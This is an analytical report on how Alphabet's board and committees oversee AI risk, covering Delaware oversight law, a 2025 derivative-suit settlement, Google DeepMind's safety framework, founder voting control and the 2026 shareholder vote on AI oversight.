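# How Alphabet's board oversees AI risk and what the company discloses about it

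## Alphabet's board, its duties and the filings that describe its work

Alphabet Inc. owns Google and smaller ventures such as the self-driving car company Waymo and the drone-delivery company Wing. Through Google and its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, it develops the Gemini family of AI models, designs chips to run them and builds the models into Search, YouTube and its cloud service. Alphabet is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what its directors owe the company and its shareholders when they handle the risks of this work. Federal securities law governs what the company must tell investors, including about those risks, because its shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange.

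### Directors, managers and committees

Delaware's General Corporation Law puts the business of every company under the direction of a board. Allen (1996), then head of the state's business court, the Court of Chancery, explained in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that the law requires directors to authorize only the largest acts. His examples were mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the choice and pay of the chief executive. Officers and employees make nearly all the other decisions, and the directors never see most of them.

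Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, runs the company with his senior managers. Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, oversees the teams responsible for AI development policy, legal matters, risk and compliance. Managers like these would ordinarily decide when to release a particular model. The board's job is to choose the chief executive, test the strategy and make sure it learns of serious trouble in time. It depends heavily on the managers it supervises for that information. Management prepares a company-wide risk assessment each year and reports its findings to the directors. The directors can also hire outside advisers at Alphabet's expense without asking management first.

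Ten people sat on the board as of Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), dated April 24, and all ten were standing for re-election that June. The board classes seven of them as independent:

- John Hennessy, the chair, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University
- Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at the California Institute of Technology
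- Marty Chávez, a partner at the asset manager Sixth Street and former chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs
- John Doerr, chair of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins
- Roger Ferguson, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve
- Ram Shriram, managing partner of the investment firm Sherpalo Ventures
- Robin Washington, president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce

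The other three are Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. In August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), Demis Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory. Those are management posts, and chairing Google DeepMind does not come with a seat on Alphabet's board.

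"Independent" has a fairly narrow meaning here. The board applies the criteria of Nasdaq and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. These criteria mainly concern employment, family ties and payments between a director and the company. A long association with the founders does not disqualify a director. Shriram joined the board in 1998, the same year as Page and Brin, and Doerr joined in 1999.

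A board does much of its detailed work in committees, small groups of directors who take on one subject and report back to the rest. Each of Alphabet's five standing committees has a published charter in which the board sets out the committee's duties and powers. In the charter of the Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee, for example, the board specifies who may call a meeting, keeps the right to remove members at any time and lists the committee's tasks, beginning with the company's general pay strategy.

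| Committee | What it is for | Members | Meetings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Financial reporting, the outside auditor, and infrastructure risks such as reliability and capacity | Ferguson (chair), Chávez, Washington | 13 |
| Risk and Compliance | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and compliance with the law | Ferguson (chair), Chávez, Washington | 1 (created in October) |
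| Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation | Executive pay, management development, workplace culture | Washington (chair), Doerr, Shriram | 5 |
| Nominating and Corporate Governance | Candidates for the board, succession, the board's own rules | Hennessy (chair), Arnold | 4 |
| Executive | Administrative action on certain high-level business and strategic matters | Page (chair), Brin, Pichai | 0 |

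The Risk and Compliance Committee, created as a result of a lawsuit settlement in 2025, has its own charter and agenda for legal and operational risks. Its three members also make up the Audit Committee, which reviews the accounts.

Alphabet does not mention AI in any of its five committee descriptions. When the board urged shareholders to reject a 2026 proposal on AI oversight, it said that the full board is ultimately responsible for AI risk, with support from the committees. In practice, different AI problems could go to different committees or to the full board. The Audit Committee would probably handle a capacity failure in a data center, and the Risk and Compliance Committee would probably handle a regulator's investigation of a chatbot. The full board keeps strategy for itself, including how fast to push ahead against competitors.

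Outsiders have to compare documents because the company's own pages are inconsistent. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, which the board last revised in January 2026, list only four standing committees and omit Risk and Compliance, which had then existed for three months. The omission looks like a drafting error, but it has no legal effect either way, because the board describes the guidelines as a flexible framework and says it does not intend to bind itself by them.

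### Shares, votes and filings

Shareholders elect the directors every year. Each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share carries ten and Class C shares carry none. Class A and Class B holders vote together on every item. In a company with 100 Class A shares and 20 Class B shares, for example, the Class B holders would own a sixth of those shares but cast 200 of the 300 votes, enough to decide any vote on which they agreed. Page and Brin hold most of Alphabet's votes through their Class B shares.

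Before each annual meeting, Alphabet sends shareholders a proxy statement that describes the board, share ownership, executive pay and the items on the ballot. A shareholder who meets the SEC's conditions can add a shareholder proposal to the ballot, typically a request that the board publish a report or adopt a policy. The company prints the proposal alongside the board's reply. The 2026 ballot had ten shareholder proposals, several about AI, and the board recommended voting against all of them. Such proposals are not binding, so the board could decline to act on one even if a majority voted for it.

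The other main document is the Form 10-K, the annual report that a listed company files with the SEC. Form 10-Q is the shorter quarterly report. The 10-K contains the audited accounts and, in Item 1A, the risk factors, which are warnings about things that could harm the company or its investors. They are written for people deciding whether to buy or hold the shares, so a company that discloses that its AI products might cause harm is not promising to do anything about it.

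Alphabet assigns its Risk and Compliance Committee to review the risk disclosures in the 10-K and the proxy statement, so directors have some influence over the wording. In its 2026 proxy statement, Alphabet also limited how far readers can hold it to its statements about investing in and developing AI. It classed them as forward-looking and accepted no duty to update them unless the law requires it.

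### The duty of oversight

Delaware judges have developed a duty for directors to watch for trouble inside the company. Shareholders enforce it through derivative suits, which they bring on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors and officers. The modern form of the duty dates from a 1996 case involving Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after federal prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for patient referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the employees involved.

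In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read that ruling narrowly. He accepted that directors may trust their employees, but said they cannot supervise a company without information, so they must try in good faith to make sure that a reporting system exists and will bring important facts to them in time. He left the system's level of detail to their business judgment. He also said that directors would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. He set this very high bar because he thought capable people would refuse to serve as directors if they could be held personally liable for every corporate disaster, which would leave shareholders worse off.

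Allen approved a settlement without holding a trial. Under it, Caremark's board agreed to create a Compliance and Ethics Committee that would meet at least four times a year. He called the benefits "very modest", partly because the company already had a working compliance committee, but approved the deal because he thought the claims were extremely weak. A new committee created under a settlement is therefore poor evidence that the directors had breached their duty or that the change is significant.

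Ten years later the state's Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard and stated it more exactly. A plaintiff, wrote Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, must show one of two things:

- the directors utterly failed to put any reporting system or controls in place; or
- they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so cut themselves off from warnings that needed their attention.

On either route, the plaintiff must also show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, because carelessness is not enough. Delaware lets a company protect its directors from paying damages for a lack of care, but not for bad faith. Holland treated conscious neglect as bad faith and a breach of the duty of loyalty.

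The facts of *Stone* show how demanding the test is. Employees of AmSouth, a bank in the southeastern United States, failed to report suspicious transactions connected with a Ponzi scheme, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The Treasury's financial-crimes bureau concluded that the bank's anti-money-laundering program lacked adequate board oversight. The shareholders still lost their case. A consultant's report described a compliance department of nineteen people, annual presentations to the board and quarterly oversight by a board committee. Holland considered this a reasonable system and thought the plaintiffs were treating a bad outcome as proof of bad faith.

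Procedure also makes these cases difficult, because the decision to sue normally belongs to the board. A shareholder must either ask the directors to sue or show, with specific facts, that asking would be pointless because too few of them could judge the matter impartially. Most unsuccessful oversight suits fail at this stage, before any trial. When a court assesses directors' impartiality, it looks beyond the stock exchange's definition of independence. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that one director could fairly decide whether to sue the chief executive, because the executive's family had given the director his career and led a campaign to name a college building after him.

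*Marchand* is also the leading example of an oversight claim that survived. Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. A shareholder used section 220, a Delaware law, to obtain company records and based the complaint on them. Managers had received ten positive listeria tests during 2014. The board's minutes for that year recorded only one discussion of sanitation, a September report that an outside audit had gone well. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

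The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited its plants and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine answered that this described the work of managers and inspectors, and that nobody had shown the board had a system for keeping itself informed about food safety. He called food safety "mission critical" for this company and let the suit go ahead. The court held only that the facts in the complaint, if true, supported an inference of bad faith, and did not find the directors liable.

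Written records therefore matter to both sides. Strine observed that plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that the board had a relevant committee, a routine for reports or an outside monitor. If the minutes don't mention a central danger, a judge may infer at this early stage that the directors never discussed it. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) concluded from the case that boards should document their deliberations well enough to prove they met the duty. They were writing for Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm that had represented two Blue Bell executives in it.

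How this would apply to AI at Alphabet is less clear. Blue Bell had one product with an obvious risk of killing people, while Alphabet has many businesses. All three cases also involved legal or safety rules that already applied to the company, and an AI system could do serious damage without anyone breaking a specific rule. A plaintiff could answer that Alphabet calls its own strategy "AI-first", so it can't easily argue that AI is peripheral. Even then, a committee with a written charter covering legal and operational risk would make the first route in *Stone* very difficult. The plaintiff would probably need the second, which requires showing that directors received a particular warning and knowingly ignored it.

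The evidence for that would be in minutes and board papers, which are private. Alphabet expects its directors to keep their deliberations confidential and leaves management to speak for the company. A shareholder with a proper purpose can demand records under section 220, as the plaintiff did at Blue Bell, and parts of those records may later appear in a complaint or ruling. Everyone else has to rely on charters, filings, votes and court papers. These show that Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee met once in 2025 and which three directors belonged to it, but not whether they discussed AI.

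## How a 2025 lawsuit settlement changed which directors oversee risk

Until October 2025, the Audit and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board both reviewed the company's accounts and oversaw its legal and regulatory risks. Scott+Scott, a law firm acting for shareholders, argued in its *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) that compliance had to compete with accounting and financial controls for the directors' attention.

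The old committee also oversaw civil and human rights, a duty that neither of its successors has. The board added it to the committee's charter in 2020, according to investors who put a proposal on AI oversight on the 2026 ballot. In their proposal, which Alphabet printed in its proxy statement, they wrote that the board removed the duty in October 2025 from the charters of both the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee. That can't be quite right, because the Risk and Compliance Committee had no earlier charter. But the board did not dispute the main point in its reply, and neither current charter mentions human rights.

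### The suit against the directors

Two public pension funds brought the derivative suit that ended this arrangement. One covers Detroit's police and firefighters, and the other covers employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania. According to Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), the funds first used their inspection rights to obtain board papers, then sued in a California federal court on December 3, 2021. They named twelve current and former directors, including Page, Brin, Pichai and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. They accused all twelve of breaching their duties to the company, and also claimed unjust enrichment and waste of corporate assets.

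The case was about competition law, not the safety of AI models. The funds alleged that for more than a decade the directors let antitrust risks build up in Google's search, digital advertising and Play app store businesses, despite a series of official investigations. Scott+Scott blamed decisions that made money in the short term but that product teams had made without review by a compliance specialist. AI came up mainly as the next market where Google might unfairly favor its own products.

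The defendants denied wrongdoing and argued that the funds could not show that asking the board to sue would have been pointless. The settlement left both questions undecided. The court had paused the case in April 2022 while the antitrust cases against Google went ahead. The two sides negotiated through a mediator, agreed on the main terms in March 2025, and filed the settlement on May 30. Judge Rita Lin gave final approval on September 30 and entered judgment on October 22, the same day the board adopted the new committee's charter.

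Nine of Alphabet's ten directors in 2026 had been defendants in the lawsuit. The exception is Chávez, who joined in 2022. So two of the three members of the Risk and Compliance Committee, Ferguson and Washington, were among the directors the funds had accused of poor oversight. The accusation is not evidence against either of them, but the settlement did not bring in new directors to oversee risk.

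### What Alphabet agreed to do

| Term | What Alphabet must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Create a board committee to oversee regulatory and compliance matters, and narrow the old committee to audit | At least four years from final approval |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Maintain a council of senior vice presidents who report to the chief executive, meeting at least quarterly | At least four years |
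| Trust & Compliance Steering Committee | Maintain a group of vice presidents to support the council, meeting at least six times a year | At least four years |
| Compliance staff and procedures | Run a central compliance function that assesses risks, tests controls and works with product teams | At least four years |
| Google Chat records | Preserve the messages of employees whom lawyers have told to keep evidence | At least four years |
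| Spending | Spend at least $500 million on compliance worldwide | Up to ten years from the settlement's effective date |

None of these terms requires a director to pay anything, and the $500 million goes to Alphabet's own compliance work. The funds' lawyers planned to ask for another $80 million in fees and expenses. Alphabet agreed not to oppose the request and to use the defendants' insurance to pay it where possible.

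The four-year minimum runs out at the end of September 2029. The board can change some terms earlier if it decides in good faith that they are against the company's interests. It must take advice from outside lawyers, record its reasons, keep the change narrow and give the funds' lawyers 30 days' notice, but it does not need the court's consent. The clause covers the new board committee, which the judge came to value most in the deal, but not the spending or the two management bodies.

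By the end of March 2027, the Risk and Compliance Committee must receive an update on how far Alphabet has carried out the settlement's terms. The settlement does not require Alphabet to publish the update.

### The judge's two doubts

The $500 million was a minimum total, and Alphabet did not promise that any of it would be new spending. In *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, Lin (2025) asked how much the company had expected to spend over the next ten years without the settlement. Alphabet's lawyers gave no figure in *Defendants’ Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) and said the company did not track compliance spending centrally. They argued that the settlement was valuable because it guaranteed spending that the company could otherwise cut at any time.

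Lin found this hard to believe from a company committing half a billion dollars. At a hearing on July 8, recorded in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025), she compared the commitment to promising her teenage son an allowance of at least $15 when he had been getting $20 for years. Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, then gave spending figures for "reg ready", a project begun in 2022 to centralize compliance work that units such as YouTube had been doing separately. Alphabet had spent $11 million on the project in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. He added that these figures left out a lot of other compliance work, such as preventing money laundering through Google Pay.

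Lin concluded that Alphabet would probably have spent far more than $500 million on compliance over ten years even without the settlement, and Feldman agreed. Lin had the company post the transcript online so that shareholders could see this for themselves.

A month later Scott+Scott still described the commitment as nearly four times what Alphabet had spent on regulatory readiness in the previous three years. The arithmetic is correct, since the three figures add up to $129 million, but the firm was comparing ten years of spending with three. Spread evenly, $500 million is $50 million a year, well below the 2024 figure for this one project. At the 2024 rate, Alphabet would reach the total in about six and a half years. The firm was seeking its fee at the time, so it had a financial reason to make the commitment look large.

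Feldman told Lin that an earlier settlement had committed Alphabet to spend $310 million over ten years from 2020, and that the company had spent nearly all of it in five. He offered this as evidence that Alphabet keeps such promises, but it also suggests that the minimum was too low to make much difference.

Lin also doubted that a better system for delivering warnings would help, because the funds had alleged that directors heard repeated warnings and ignored them because insiders controlled the board. Scott+Scott answered in a short paragraph of its *Response to June 18, 2025 Court Order (ECF No. 90) Requesting Supplemental* (2025), where the firm said that direct and regular oversight would help the board engage with future warnings.

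At the hearing, Patrick Coughlin, the funds' lead lawyer, said the board's minutes recorded some warnings, including complaints in Europe about Google's search contracts, but that nothing changed afterward. He said many other problems never reached the directors. One was Google's position in online advertising, where it acted for both advertisers and publishers and also ran the exchange between them. An executive had remarked that somebody was going to challenge the company over this. Coughlin said the old committee was more worried about the audited numbers, and that the funds would not have settled without a separate committee.

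Lin accepted that unreported warnings were part of the problem, and she saw value in a management council whose members report to the chief executive and could raise an alarm. The council is a reasonable remedy for warnings that never reach directors, but it does little about directors who receive a warning and do nothing. Lin acknowledged that the committee did not address insider control directly, though she found it hard to imagine a reform that would. The committee may do no more than leave better evidence. It must keep minutes of every meeting, and shareholders who suspect that directors breached their duty of oversight by knowingly ignoring a warning could ask to inspect those minutes.

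The lawsuit appears to have led to the new board committee, but its role in the other changes is less clear. Alphabet acknowledged that it had started building the management bodies and the central compliance function after the funds sued but before the settlement, and had already changed its chat policy. Lin thought government investigations were the likelier reason for those changes. The board committee was the one major piece not yet in place. Feldman called it "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and said he did not believe the company would otherwise have agreed to it. Both sides had a motive to credit the lawsuit because they wanted the judge to approve the deal, but the timing supports their account. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders at the front of the proxy statement, Hennessy presented the committee as a reflection of the board's commitment to robust oversight and did not mention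 the suit.

### What the two charters cover

Hennessy also wrote that the revised charters would strengthen risk management as the board considered the issues raised by generative AI. But neither charter contains the term "AI."

The charter on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page lists broad categories of risk, and an AI system could cause harm in any of them. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*, revised the same day, keeps that committee's general duty to discuss "major risk exposures" with management, so the two committees' work still overlaps.

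The Risk and Compliance Committee can investigate matters brought to its attention, with full access to the company's records, facilities and employees. It must meet at least four times a year and review how well the code of conduct is working.

The charter is much looser about when managers must tell the committee about problems. They report to it "as necessary or appropriate", and the committee reports to the full board on the same terms or when the board asks. The charter does not specify who decides what is necessary. Alphabet said in its 2026 proxy statement that the committee receives "regular updates" from management, which is a stronger commitment than the charter's.

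Another clause, which matters more for AI, exempts the committee from responsibility for any risk that the full board or another committee oversees directly. The board told shareholders in 2026 that it already oversees AI risk itself, and does so effectively, with this committee helping "as needed".

Together, these statements leave the committee's responsibility for AI uncertain. If the full board's work on AI counts as direct oversight, the committee is not responsible for it under the charter. The board evidently does not read the clause so strictly, since it expects the committee to help. But it has not published a rule for when that help is needed, and the committee could decline an AI question without breaching its charter.

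The board defends the arrangement by arguing that AI affects nearly everything Alphabet does, from privacy and competition to child safety, and that broad categories let the committees adapt as risks change. It also argued that AI strategy deserves the attention of all ten directors, several of whom have deep technical knowledge. This argument is fair for strategy but weaker for specific hazards, because somebody has to read the test results and follow up, and a full board that met eight times in 2025 has many other matters to discuss.

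The settlement required Alphabet to remove certain regulatory and compliance provisions from the old charter, and the board may have thought these included the human rights wording. Nothing in the settlement stopped the board from putting that wording in the new charter. The board now says it oversees AI's human rights risks directly, so a general assurance in a proxy statement has replaced a committee's written duty.

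Coughlin had complained that the audit directors were too busy with the accounts, yet Alphabet appointed the same three people to the new committee. Having a separate agenda and minutes for compliance is some improvement, but it doesn't give them more time.

The 2025 meeting counts are a poor basis for comparing the two committees because the new one existed for only the last ten weeks of the year. Its single meeting fits a schedule of four a year. Most of the Audit Committee's thirteen meetings probably took place before the split, when the same directors also covered compliance. The 2026 figures, which Alphabet would normally publish in its next proxy statement, will allow a better comparison. In mid-2026 the company's website still showed the October 2025 charters and the same three members.

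### Who would tell the directors about a dangerous model

Suppose Google DeepMind tests a new Gemini model and finds signs that it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) contains Google DeepMind's own rules for this situation. They center on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Staff also set an alert threshold below each level to warn them that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

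If the model crosses the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level, consulting outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan, which would usually involve tighter security around the model and safeguards against misuse. If staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may adjust the threshold instead. A model that has reached the critical level needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before public release. For misuse risks such as this one, Google DeepMind does not require a safety case before using the model internally or developing it further.

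Managers then decide on the launch. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a yearly account of its work on responsible AI, says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Other reviewers examine the products built on each model. Neither that description nor the framework's steps for assessing and accepting risk mention telling a director. The framework lets an "appropriate governance function" accept the risk of a limited release, for example to a few trusted testers, but those steps do not identify that function. Version 3.1 of the framework added a section on governance, which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, called "thin". The analysis also said that the framework still depended on internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

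Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, is the most obvious person to pass the news up. He also co-chairs the Trust & Compliance Council, which under the settlement helps the Risk and Compliance Committee monitor compliance and discusses risks that the company has rated high or critical. The committee's charter allows Walker to contact it at any time but does not require him to.

Managers might also include the finding in the annual company-wide risk assessment, although that could come months after the launch, or raise it at a full board meeting, where the board says it regularly discusses AI strategy. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, which focuses on artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Some of Alphabet's directors sit on it alongside senior managers, which gives them a more direct view of the subject than either committee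 charter provides. But the council makes recommendations on long-term opportunities and risks, and Google does not describe it as approving launches or handling urgent warnings. Google does not name the directors or give a meeting schedule in its published description of the council.

The news could reach the directors in several ways, and in a case this serious it probably would. But the charters, the settlement and the framework's risk procedures set no deadline for telling the directors and do not name a manager who must do it. Alphabet may have stricter internal rules that it does not publish. Managers must give the Risk and Compliance Committee any information it reasonably requests about its work, but someone on the committee would first have to know there was something to ask about.

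If the same model instead appeared to break a European AI rule, the case would clearly fall within the committee's duty to oversee how Alphabet prevents, detects and responds to its main compliance risks. The $500 million is also meant for this kind of work, and Feldman told Lin that within two years most of it might go to AI regulation in Europe. The settlement therefore helps most with AI risks already covered by law. If a dangerous capability breaks no rule, whether the board hears about it still depends on managers.

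## Founder control and the 2026 shareholder vote on AI oversight

At Alphabet's annual meeting on June 5, 2026, shareholders voted on a request from some investors to give the company's directors a written duty to oversee AI. The request could not have passed unless Larry Page or Sergey Brin supported it.

On April 6, the date that determined who could vote, Alphabet had 5.82 billion Class A shares and 835.8 million Class B shares. Class B shares have ten votes each, so they carried 8.36 billion of the 14.18 billion votes. Alphabet's proxy statement lists Page with 27.4% of the voting power and Brin with 25.3%, for a total of 52.7%. Their Class B shares made up about 6% of all Alphabet shares, including the non-voting Class C. BlackRock, the largest outside holder listed, had 2.5% of the voting power.

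Neither founder has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the result. When they agree, their 52.7% of the voting power becomes a larger share of the votes cast, because many Class A holders don't vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a filings-data vendor's analysis, counts 12.37 billion votes on each shareholder proposal that June. If Page and Brin voted all their shares, they cast about 60% of those votes.

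### How the structure arose and whether it ends

Google already had its ten-vote share class when it went public in 2004. Page and Brin told investors they were creating a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons". But each Class A share the company later issued to pay employees or buy other businesses would dilute their votes a little. In 2012 they proposed a third class with no votes, and Google distributed it to shareholders in 2014. Investors who put an equal-voting proposal on the 2026 ballot wrote that insiders had used their ten-vote shares to pass the plan despite other shareholders' opposition.

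Alphabet now grants staff stock awards in non-voting Class C shares, so the awards reduce the founders' share of the company but not their share of the votes. At the 2026 meeting, shareholders approved another 200 million Class C shares for these awards.

Alphabet's share structure has no expiry date. The investors seeking equal voting asked the board to phase it out, suggesting seven years. Under the terms Google published for its initial public offering, Class B shares generally become Class A when their owner transfers them to an outsider. They also convert after a founder's death, although the other founder could keep control of the votes for nine months. When Google created Class C, Page and Brin also agreed that, broadly, neither would sell his non-voting shares while keeping all his Class B shares. This prevents one way of cashing out without giving up control, but it doesn't require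 either man to sell any shares.

### What would end the founders' majority

The founders held 7.48 billion votes in April 2026. Their share of the vote would fall to half if Alphabet issued about 778 million more Class A shares, bringing the total to 14.96 billion votes. Alphabet (2026) announced on June 1 that the investment company Berkshire Hathaway would buy Class A shares at $351.81 each. At that price, 778 million shares would cost about $274 billion.

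Berkshire's purchase was part of a fundraising for AI data centers and other uses. The offerings grew to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), an announcement by the law firm that represented Alphabet. If Alphabet issued the full amount as Class A shares at Berkshire's price, it would add about 256 million shares, and the founders would still hold 51.8% of the votes.

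The real effect on the founders' voting power should be smaller. Alphabet planned to divide the ordinary shares, the Berkshire sale and a set of preferred shares evenly between Class A and Class C, and the preferred shares do not have to convert until May 2029. The remaining $40 billion is a program for selling both classes gradually, mostly to offset a change in how the company covers taxes on employees' stock awards. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter. At that pace, ending the founders' majority would take more than five years even if all the stock sold were Class A. Buying back Class A shares increases the founders' share of the vote, and Alphabet spent $45.7 billion on buybacks across its share classes in 2025.

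The founders could end their majority with a much smaller transaction. A holder can convert a Class B share into a Class A share at any time, which cuts its votes from ten to one. If Page and Brin converted and sold about 71 million Class B shares, under a tenth of what they own, they would drop to half of the votes. At Berkshire's price, those shares were worth about $25 billion. If they kept the converted shares, they would need to convert about 86 million to reach the same point.

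If the founders' share of the voting power fell to half, they would no longer be certain to win every vote, but they would probably still win. In June 2026, all other shareholders together cast about 4.9 billion votes on each proposal, about 2.6 billion fewer than the founders had. To outvote the founders, the other shareholders would have to turn out in far greater numbers and agree with one another.

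### Proposal 12 and the case for it

Proposal 12 came from the United Church of Canada's pension plan and other investors, represented by the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group. They wanted the board to give the Audit Committee formal oversight of responsible AI development and of AI risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would review Alphabet's AI strategy, regulatory risks, and how the company carries out its own AI policies, then bring anything it judged significant to the full board.

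If the board had adopted all of this, three named directors would have been responsible for AI oversight, and the committee would probably have kept regular minutes on it. But the committee would have gained no power over the release of a model, and managers would not have had to report dangerous test results to it.

In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter urging other shareholders to vote yes, SHARE complained mainly that responsibility for AI oversight was diffuse. The full board and three committees all had some part in it, but no charter assigned it to any of them. Shareholders therefore could not be sure that anyone monitored AI risks systematically, or that managers had a set route for raising them. This is a fair reading of the charters. SHARE also observed that Alphabet had not explained the division of labor since the 2025 restructuring until it replied to this proposal.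 The proposal therefore led to some disclosure, even though it was bound to be voted down.

The investors had a much weaker case for choosing the Audit Committee. The lawsuit settlement had just limited that committee to audit work, and Proposal 12 would have widened its role again by adding a large new subject. SHARE's letter referred more loosely to "relevant" committees, but the text put to the vote named the Audit Committee. The investors also cited the settlement as an example of weak AI governance becoming costly, although the lawsuit was about competition law.

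SHARE's best example was Google's change to its 2018 AI Principles. In February 2025, Google removed a commitment not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, including certain weapons and surveillance. SHARE wrote that shareholders were left wondering whether the board had known. In its reply, the board praised the 2018 principles as a guide to the company's work but did not mention the deletion or say whether directors had reviewed it.

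However, the timing also counts against the proposal. The Audit and Compliance Committee's charter included civil and human rights until October 2025, so a written duty of roughly the kind SHARE wanted was already in force when Google dropped the commitment that February. Google made the change anyway, and the board did not tell shareholders what directors thought of it. The directors may have discussed it thoroughly in private, but if so, the charter did not improve transparency, which was much of what SHARE hoped to gain.

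### Other companies' charters and what investors say they want

Microsoft's board committee on environmental, social and public policy matters has responsible AI in its charter, and Meta's committee on privacy and product compliance has generative AI in its charter, according to SHARE. Accenture, the consulting firm, uses its audit committee instead. That committee's charter lists AI among the risks to review when it discusses the company's policies for managing risk.

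These examples answer the objection that naming AI would restrict directors, since the Accenture wording leaves its committee almost complete freedom. But a duty to discuss a list of risks is easy to satisfy, and SHARE gave no evidence that companies with such language handle AI better than companies without it.

SHARE also cited a 2026 survey by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Almost half of the US investors who responded thought a company should put board oversight of AI into a committee charter or similar document. Glass Lewis also found that 63% of the S&P 100, a group of the largest US companies, had assigned AI to a specific committee, so Alphabet's arrangement is unusual among its peers, though not rare. However, even the general idea lacked majority support in the survey, and a company can assign AI to a committee without changing its charter.

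### The board's reply

The board replied that all ten directors are already responsible for AI. This is true in law and would remain true if a committee did the detailed work. Alphabet's full board is also ultimately responsible for the accounts, and it still has an Audit Committee.

The board's defense of broad charters is inconsistent, because it assigns the Audit Committee specific infrastructure risks such as capacity. It could name AI in the same way and keep the general wording. SHARE similarly argued that a formal duty need not prevent directors from responding to new risks.

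Much of the directors' technical expertise lies outside the Risk and Compliance Committee. Neither Hennessy nor Arnold, whose laboratory uses AI to design enzymes, sits on the committee. Chávez, who has a master's degree in computer science, serves on it with an economist and a finance executive. Page, Brin and Pichai know AI best, but they are not independent directors. Expertise helps directors understand a warning once they receive it, but SHARE was asking who would make sure that warnings reached them.

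The investors made a stronger case than the board on whether AI belongs in a charter, but the board had good reason to reject the proposed text. Alphabet could have met most of SHARE's concern by adding a sentence to the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter instead, but it didn't offer to.

### How shareholders voted

Proposal 12 won 3.7% of the votes. Three other proposals on the ballot dealt with AI:

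- Vancity Investment Management asked for an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about AI-generated falsehoods. It cited a finding by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information, that Gemini spread false claims nearly 17% of the time. The board answered that Google tests its models extensively and watermarks their output.
- The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked for a yearly report on the risks of using data unethically in AI. The board replied that Google already tracks where its AI data comes from.
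- Inspire Investing asked for a report on water use and AI development, and the board pointed to its existing environmental reports.

The table lists these alongside similar requests from 2024. The 2024 vote shares are calculated from the counts in Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), which reported that year's results. Abstentions count in the total.

| Request | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 without Class B (estimate) |
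|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of AI | 7.4% | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| AI-generated misinformation | 17.6% | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Human rights effects of AI-driven ad targeting | 18.5% | Not on the ballot | – |
| Use of data in AI | Not on the ballot | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Water use and AI | Not on the ballot | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| One vote per share | 31.3% | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so the last column is an estimate from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. It assumes that every Class B holder voted and followed the board's advice. For Proposal 12, the estimate subtracts those holders' 8.36 billion votes from the 11.86 billion against. The 461 million votes in favor are then 11.5% of the roughly 4 billion votes that remain.

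The assumption is probably not exactly right, since people other than current directors and officers own about 8% of the Class B shares. But 11.5% is still the most support the proposal can have had among the Class A votes cast. If some Class B holders voted for Proposal 12, fewer of the votes for it came from Class A. If some didn't vote, more of the votes against it came from Class A.

Founder control therefore can't by itself explain the defeat. Outside shareholders were willing to vote against the board. On the same estimate, nearly all of them wanted equal voting and a majority opposed the executive pay plan, but they chose not to vote against the board on AI oversight.

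The largest index funds evidently didn't give the proposal their full support. In filings from early 2024, BlackRock reported holding about 357 million Class A shares and Vanguard about 494 million. If those figures are still roughly right, Vanguard's shares alone outnumbered all the votes in favor. US mutual funds must publish how they voted but not why, and Alphabet reports only the totals.

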